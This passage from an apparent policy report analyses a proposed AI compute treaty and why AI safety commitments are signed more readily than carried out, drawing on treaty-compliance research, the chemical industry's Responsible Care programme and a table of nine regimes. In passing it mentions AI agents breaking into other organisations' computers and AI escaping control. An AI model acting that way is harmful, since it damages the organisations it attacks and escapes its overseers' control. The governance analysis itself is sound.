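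Governments are more willing to sign a treaty that they can leave, particularly when their views of the risks may change within months. Finke adds that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to break the rules. But an easy exit also gives the other signatories less reason to rely on the treaty. Suppose a treaty bars a country from using one of its data centres for training. The country could save money by dismantling the data centre, but rebuilding it would take 12 months. If a rival can leave with four months' notice, the country could be eight months behind when the rival starts training. Both countries will probably keep their data centres ready, so they will be able to resume the race quickly. A treaty with an easy exit might therefore attract more signatures but do less to change what states prepare for.

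Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. He mainly worries that a country outside the treaty could acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short, though about 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

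The treaty would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date has a drawback, because developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last year stockpiling chips and planning a huge training run for the day after.

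### The case against a compute treaty

Many people think the necessary political agreement is out of reach. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Trump had rejected a slowdown because America must stay ahead of China, while President Xi was promoting a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. Even the executive who had proposed pacing development conceded that the two countries might be unable to achieve a verifiable limit. In the payoff table's terms, a government that values winning the race above mutual restraint doesn't have an assurance problem, so better inspections alone may not persuade it to sign.

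Baker and colleagues reply that governments can change their minds quickly after a shock. The Cuban Missile Crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into cooperation that had seemed unlikely, and an AI disaster or near miss might do the same. American voters may also be more open to limits than their president. In an autumn 2026 AP-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, but the poll included no question about a treaty with China.

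Critics also doubt that inspectors could verify compliance, because a training run spread across many ordinary-looking buildings is easier to hide than a missile silo. According to a summary on the Russian news site 72news.ru, *Economist признал ограничение развития ИИ сложнее контроля ядерных вооружений*, The Economist argues that limits on training may be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, and that putting monitors in chips could encourage secret chip production. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Scher and Thiergart agree that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, but only if governments have enough political will to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

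A more basic objection is that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a limit, and Baker and colleagues warn that verifying compliance with a limit doesn't show that it was set at the right level. Lowering the limit over time would help, but inspectors would have to cover more projects, including smaller ones. Restricting research, as the superintelligence draft does, would also help, but research is harder to verify than chips, which inspectors can count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on how to verify research restrictions could help people evade them.

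Verification could do harm even if it worked. Inspectors might steal a country's models, and an agency with the power to shut down data centres could abuse that power. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small projects, designing the checks so that inspectors never see the underlying models and data, and requiring several countries to approve any enforcement. But that last rule would also let a violator's allies delay a shutdown. A limit on training compute would also postpone useful products, perhaps including medical ones, even if the treaty prevented a disaster.

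Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States might not need a treaty for now. If export controls kept its lead in chips and strong security prevented theft of its models, it could regulate frontier development through domestic law. American officials have considered some of the same tools for this purpose. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, in The Indian Express, describes draft rules that would make sellers monitor some small installations abroad, require software that stops buyers from linking chips into clusters, and allow for visits to sites with up to 200,000 chips. But these checks would apply only to data centres in other countries, so they would give China no assurance about what American companies were training.

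## How cost and existing practice relate to uptake

Companies and governments have signed AI commitments far more readily than they have carried out the demanding parts. The obvious explanation, the cost of measures that signatories were not already taking, fits much of the record, but so do several others.

### A rule for signing

An actor has a reason to sign a commitment when

G > (1 − s) × C + R

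where G is what it gains in reputation, legal safety and sales, C is the cost of doing everything the commitment asks, s is the share of that cost it already bears, and R is the ground it loses if its rivals abstain. Existing practice drops out because it costs the same whether the actor signs or not.

Suppose a pledge asks developers to run a set of safety tests costing $10 million a year and then wait two weeks before each release. One developer already runs 80% of the tests, measured by cost, and another runs 20%. Neither currently waits. Signing is worth $5 million a year to each. Waiting costs each developer nothing if its rivals also wait, but $4 million in sales if they don't.

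| | Already does 80% | Already does 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from signing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the new tests | $2 million | $8 million |
| Net result if rivals sign | +$3 million | −$3 million |
| Net result if rivals abstain | −$1 million | −$7 million |

The first developer should sign unless it puts the chance that its rivals abstain above 75%. The second should refuse whatever its rivals do. If only the first signs, the pledge will have a perfect compliance record but will have added only $2 million of new testing. Bringing in the second would add $8 million of testing, but that developer needs at least another $3 million in rewards or penalties to make signing worthwhile. A law that fined every developer $4 million a year for staying out would be enough. It would also push rivals to join, so the second developer would have less reason to fear losing customers.

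The percentages can mislead if they measure the share of practices rather than the share of cost, because a developer may adopt the cheap tests first. If the last fifth of the tests accounts for 60% of the cost, the first developer would have to pay $6 million and should also refuse.

The rule also assumes that signatories intend to keep their word. The second developer could sign, collect the $5 million and change nothing. If exposure would cost it $12 million, it would still gain on average as long as the chance of exposure is below about 42%. Developers with the most left to do can therefore be attracted to a pledge that nobody checks, whereas good checks make a pledge attractive to those that have already done most of the work.

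### What high compliance can hide

Political scientists have debated a similar problem in treaties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars found that states mostly keep their agreements even when nobody punishes violations. They blamed most failures on unclear wording, governments that lacked the capacity to comply, and economic or social changes outside anyone's control. They recommended technical help, openness and better ways of settling disputes, and saw little use for sanctions.

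Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept the finding of high compliance but dispute the lesson drawn from it. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%. A board member counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a neighbouring district, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

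Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can directly observe what states would have done, so the researchers suggest estimating it from what states were doing when they signed, or from the trend before then.

In a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%, deeper tariff cuts require threats of longer retaliation. Both countries gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating. To sustain a cut of 5%, each has to threaten two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. States that can't or won't punish each other can therefore sustain only shallow treaties, and they comply with those.

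The historical examples mostly fit. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 required cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Countries had made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol. In the 1990s, governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers while also making it much harder for a country that broke the rules to block retaliation. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some treaties required large changes with little enforcement, such as the START agreement, which cut nuclear warheads by about 40%. They doubt how much START shows, since the Soviet Union was falling apart and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

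That doubt also exposes a weakness in their argument, which becomes hard to refute if researchers can explain away a deep treaty by saying that circumstances had changed. Their evidence also comes from a set of well-known cases rather than a sample. Still, their warning applies directly to AI pledges, where a company's compliance means little without a record of what it did before the pledge.

### Whether commitments also change conduct

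A commitment may attract actors that already comply and still make them more likely to keep complying. Researchers have tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons published evidence that states that had made this promise tended to keep it.

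von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the promise caused the good behaviour. Suppose that 90 of 100 countries that make the promise keep payments free, compared with 40 of 100 that don't. The promise seems to raise compliance by 50 percentage points. But if 80 of the signatories would have kept payments free anyway, it changed the conduct of only ten countries. The other 40 points come from selection, because different kinds of countries chose to sign. von Stein argued that researchers must allow for all the reasons states sign, including ones they can't observe directly, such as a government's determination to keep its markets open. When she did so, she found little sign that the promise itself constrained anyone.

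Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening doesn't refute the claim that treaties change behaviour. A bank lends mainly to people who would probably repay anyway, but it still needs the contract when one of them runs into trouble. They also criticised von Stein's statistical method, which relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved reasons for signing vary. They calculated that selection explained little of the difference between her results and Simmons's.

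The theoretical objection is convincing, but the statistical dispute is harder to settle because any correction for unmeasured causes depends on assumptions about them. AI researchers face the same problem with far fewer cases, since there are about 190 states but perhaps ten frontier developers.

Extending the earlier trend, as Downs and colleagues suggest, gives a rough estimate of the Seoul commitments' effect. Three companies published safety frameworks in roughly the eight months before the summit. At that pace, about four more would have done so in the next ten months, making seven by March 2025. METR counted twelve. On this estimate, the commitments led companies to publish about five extra frameworks, or to publish them sooner. A trend based on three companies is very weak evidence, and the EU's coming rules could account for some of the five, but the count suggests that the commitments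 did more than sort companies by their existing practices.

Anthropic's experience supports both sides of the argument. The company built new safeguards to meet its own policy, but it withdrew its promise to pause, which was probably the most expensive part of that policy.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-studied example of a pledge that nobody enforced. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public approval of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association launched the programme in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. One code, for instance, called for continuing cuts in waste without specifying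 their size. Members assessed themselves, and no outsider had to verify the results. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law required from factories, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. This let them compare members with non-members, and the years before the programme with those after it.

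They found that dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme. Larger firms, firms with well-known names, and firms that made mainly chemicals were also more likely to belong, and all three had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members made up less than a tenth of the firms but owned roughly a third of the facilities.

After 1990, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to others in the same branch of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after the programme began. Their safer conclusion is that they found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could report large reductions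 that had little to do with the programme.

The study measured emissions but not worker safety or accident preparedness, which the codes also covered, and its models explained only a small part of the differences in improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. Non-members improved faster after 1990, perhaps because the programme drew attention to them. Researchers who score only the signatories of an AI pledge would miss such an effect.

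*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three weaknesses of such programmes. Poor performers join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members make less effort after joining (moral hazard), and firms that stay out benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). In the example above, the developer that signs and changes nothing is a case of both adverse selection and moral hazard.

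King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a safety institute run by American nuclear power companies, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The nuclear group was smaller, faced less competition, and was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry later tightened its programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said in response to the research that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Self-regulation can therefore improve after a weak start, though here it took more than a decade and public criticism.

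### The nine cases compared

The table gives shares of a defined group where one exists. "Leading developers" means the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026.

| Case | What it asks | Main cost | Departure from existing practice | Penalty | Share signing | Share carrying out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, protect weights, publish reports | Disclosure and outside testing | Probably smaller for leading developers | None | 16 companies, no defined group | 53% of points on average | Nobody officially |
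| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework, withhold models that are too dangerous | Lost sales from a withheld model | Little for three companies, more for the rest | None | 20 companies, no defined group | 60% published, 30% with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Nobody officially |
| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Exposure of secrets and weaknesses | Mainly the auditor | None, unless a company deceives customers | Six companies | Too early to say | An auditor the company picks, and its own board |
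| Compute reporting in the EU | Notify officials above 10^25 FLOP | Sharing a commercial secret | Small, since developers can already calculate the figure | Up to 3% of turnover | Law, no signature | Not public | European Commission |
| Government testing before release | Early access to models | Delay, theft, unwelcome findings | Small for developers that already admitted testers | None | 4 of 9 leading developers have American agreements | Not public | The testers |
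| EU code for general-purpose AI | Assess risks, admit evaluators, report incidents | Outside access and legal exposure | Moderate for large developers | Fines under the AI Act | 4 of 9 leading developers signed it all, 5 of 9 the safety chapter | Mostly not public | EU AI Office |
| State laws | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Legal exposure, and audits in Illinois | Small, except for the audits | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in two states | Law, no signature | Five best-known covered companies had frameworks beforehand | State officials, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
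| Council of Europe treaty | Protect rights, assess risks, provide remedies | New laws and oversight | Small for the EU, larger for states without AI laws | None | The EU and 15 of 19 members outside it | One ratification, not in force | Other parties, once in force |
| Proposed compute treaties | Limit training, admit inspectors | Ground lost to rivals | Very large | Sanctions or loss of chips in some drafts | None | None | Inspectors, in the drafts |

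The two extremes fit the pattern that commitments get more uptake when they require less change. The only party to ratify the Council of Europe treaty already had a suitable law, and no country has joined a treaty that would make leading countries give up AI training they plan to do. But ranking the commitments by how much change they require proves little, because they differ in many other ways. Companies sign some and states sign others, some are laws that need no signature, and three have no public compliance figure.

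Because of those three gaps, the table can't show whether the threat of a fine makes companies more likely to keep a commitment. The EU's code and its compute reporting have the largest fines, but the officials who can punish a breach see the evidence in confidence. Outsiders have the best data on pledges without penalties.

Comparing parts of the same pledge is more informative than comparing different pledges, because the companies, date and penalty stay the same. Far more White House signatories joined a forum than visibly shared private information with the government, and far more described their models' abilities than published satisfactory safety evaluations. Similarly, more Seoul signatories published a framework than set conditions for halting work. In each case, more companies did the part that exposed them less or committed them to less.

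Staff time can't explain these gaps, since a developer that has already tested its model can publish the results with little extra work. Signatories seem more reluctant to reveal bad news or give up control over a release than to spend staff time. xAI's decision to sign only the longest chapter of the EU code supports this.

### Compute reporting and pre-deployment testing

Reporting training compute is much cheaper than submitting a model for testing. For a model that would bring in $1 billion in its first year, a 30-day delay for government testing would postpone more than 1,000 times as much revenue as the Commerce Department's proposed reports would have cost the developer each year. Officials learn much more from testing, but they can receive a compute figure months earlier, in time to prepare the test.

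Testing also benefits the developer far more than reporting does, because the developer learns nothing from reporting a number it supplied itself. The rule for signing depends on gains as well as costs, so the more expensive practice can be more attractive. For example, a developer would volunteer to test if testing cost $5 million and brought it $8 million in better security and customer trust, but it would not volunteer to report if reporting cost $67,000 and brought it nothing.

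Developers have volunteered for testing more than for compute reporting. Five American companies have testing agreements with the US government, while none of the major voluntary pledges covers compute. Leading developers have also become more secretive about their compute figures.

But this doesn't show that developers would refuse to report. American officials and the EU both made compute reporting compulsory from the start, so companies have had little chance to volunteer. Developers that hide their figures from rivals might still give them to officials in confidence. To make a fair comparison, a government would need to ask the same companies for confidential compute figures and model access on the same terms. The American testing centre could do this by asking its five partners to include a compute figure with each model they submit. If most agreed, the lack of voluntary reporting so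 far would be due more to what governments asked for than to developers' reluctance.

### What national rules show

Governments also choose which duties to adopt, and two surveys from 2026 show the limits of what they have adopted. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. None hosts a frontier developer as the paper defines the term, but all matter as markets or rule-makers. The researchers read laws, guidelines, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 and recorded each relevant provision separately.

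Seventeen of the twenty define general-purpose AI or something close to it. Only the EU and South Korea use a capability trigger, the category that includes compute thresholds, to decide which models their rules cover. The others mostly describe the technology or the kind of content it produces.

Evaluation is much more common on paper. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI across 16 jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI law. The paper's abstract lists only the EU as having such a duty, perhaps because the Korean law covers a broad class of "AI business operators". Ninety of the 136 provisions allow self-assessment, and 30 allow evaluation by an independent third party. Most of the provisions that call for safety testing don't specify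 what would count as a failure.

The survey also found that the strictest language often comes with the least checking. Of 39 absolute bans on particular uses, abilities or results of AI, 27 include no way to detect a breach. Conditional bans are more often part of a system that already has supervisors. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since a government gives up little by agreeing to strict terms that nobody will enforce.

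Compliance cost explains less about why these governments impose so few duties on developers, because foreign companies would bear most of the direct expense of testing frontier models. A government may instead fear that a developer will withhold its products, doubt that it can enforce a rule against a company abroad, or care more about getting access to AI than about controlling it. Schwab and colleagues also report an argument that a developer can give European customers full documentation and offer much less elsewhere, because the model stays the same. If so, other governments have to require the documentation themselves.

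The sample is biased because the researchers chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and for languages they could read. They also built their categories partly from EU law, and they counted written rules rather than what companies do.

The second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Its writers came mainly from Chinese institutions. It defines frontier AI without a compute threshold and does not count the countries that use one. Sixteen of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% have such arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, six for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling how risky systems are deployed.

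Rich countries did better overall, which supports the older view, disputed by Downs and colleagues, that limited capacity causes much non-compliance. A government can't test models without specialists and equipment. Limited capacity explains the low rate of incident reporting less well, because reporting mainly requires an office, a form and a rule about who must submit it. The low rate suggests that reluctance to reveal failures also matters, or simply that governments haven't set up reporting yet.

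Older evidence shows that a lack of expert support was not the main obstacle to testing. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, ranked nine possible policies and judged that audits and assessments before deployment, and accountability afterwards, would have the greatest effect but face the highest barriers. Most attempts to require such audits by US law had failed because of industry opposition and the expected cost and complexity. In a survey published in 2023, Jonas Schuett and co-authors asked 51 experts what companies should do, not what companies would pay for, and 98% agreed that developers of the most advanced AI should assess risks before deployment and allow outside audits.

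### Other explanations for uptake

Companies may sign to avoid or delay regulation. King's article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use outside checkers. The White House commitments of 2023 fit this pattern, since the companies promised to keep them until regulation arrived. But the threat of law can't be decisive by itself. Meta refused to sign the EU code even though the law behind it bound the company anyway, and six developers signed the accord of September 2026 under a president who had rejected guardrails. Several states had already passed laws by then, however, so the companies still had some reason to show that they could regulate themselves.

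Accidents and public distrust may matter more than either law or cost. Nash studied environmental codes in American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. Responsible Care followed the Bhopal disaster, and the 2026 accord followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Under the rule, an incident raises the gain from signing without changing the cost. But governments and companies don't always wait for an accident. The Illinois legislature passed its audit requirement before the attack on Hugging Face.

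Vague wording helps explain why more commitments are signed than carried out. A company that promises "robust" controls can partly set its own costs by choosing the cheapest interpretation of the word. This also makes the role of cost hard to measure, because two signatories of the same text may have taken on very different burdens. Vagueness doesn't always attract support, however. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement partly because the statement was not clear enough.

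The small number of frontier developers could make agreement easier. In a large industry, each company can hope that others will repair the industry's reputation, but in a small one, a leading company may gain enough from a better reputation to pay for much of the improvement itself. Holdouts are also easier to spot. However, one refusal does more damage in a small industry, since a single careless developer can lead the rest to match its speed. Having few actors clearly isn't enough, because a compute treaty would depend mainly on two countries and neither has proposed one.

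These explanations overlap too much to separate with the available evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced public criticism, a Senate investigation, the prospect of new laws and pressure from a rival's pledge, all within about two months. It then signed the accord and let in outside assessors, and any one of these pressures could have been enough to make it do so.

### What a test of cost would need

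No published study appears to isolate the effect of cost on the uptake of AI commitments. Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores or non-signatories for comparison. Schwab and colleagues counted rules but did not measure their cost. King and Lenox had ten years of data, including three from before the programme, and covered hundreds of non-members, but they measured the effect of membership rather than how firms responded to its cost.

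The closest thing so far to a test of how cost relates to uptake is the removal of the audit requirement from California's SB 53 in 2025. It shows that opponents disliked the audits, but not which of the costs they objected to.

A better test would change one burden at a time. A government could offer free testing to some developers and not to others, or promise half of them that it would finish testing within ten days. If more of the developers given that promise signed up, delay would be an obstacle. Chance could easily outweigh any effect among only about ten frontier developers, so a trial would probably have to include smaller companies, which are much more numerous but may care less about delay and secrecy. Researchers could also record what each developer does now, before the Illinois audits begin in 2028, and compare it with what the same developers and their unregulated rivals do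 afterwards. That would measure how a costly legal duty affects conduct, but it wouldn't show how many companies would have accepted audits voluntarily if they were cheaper.
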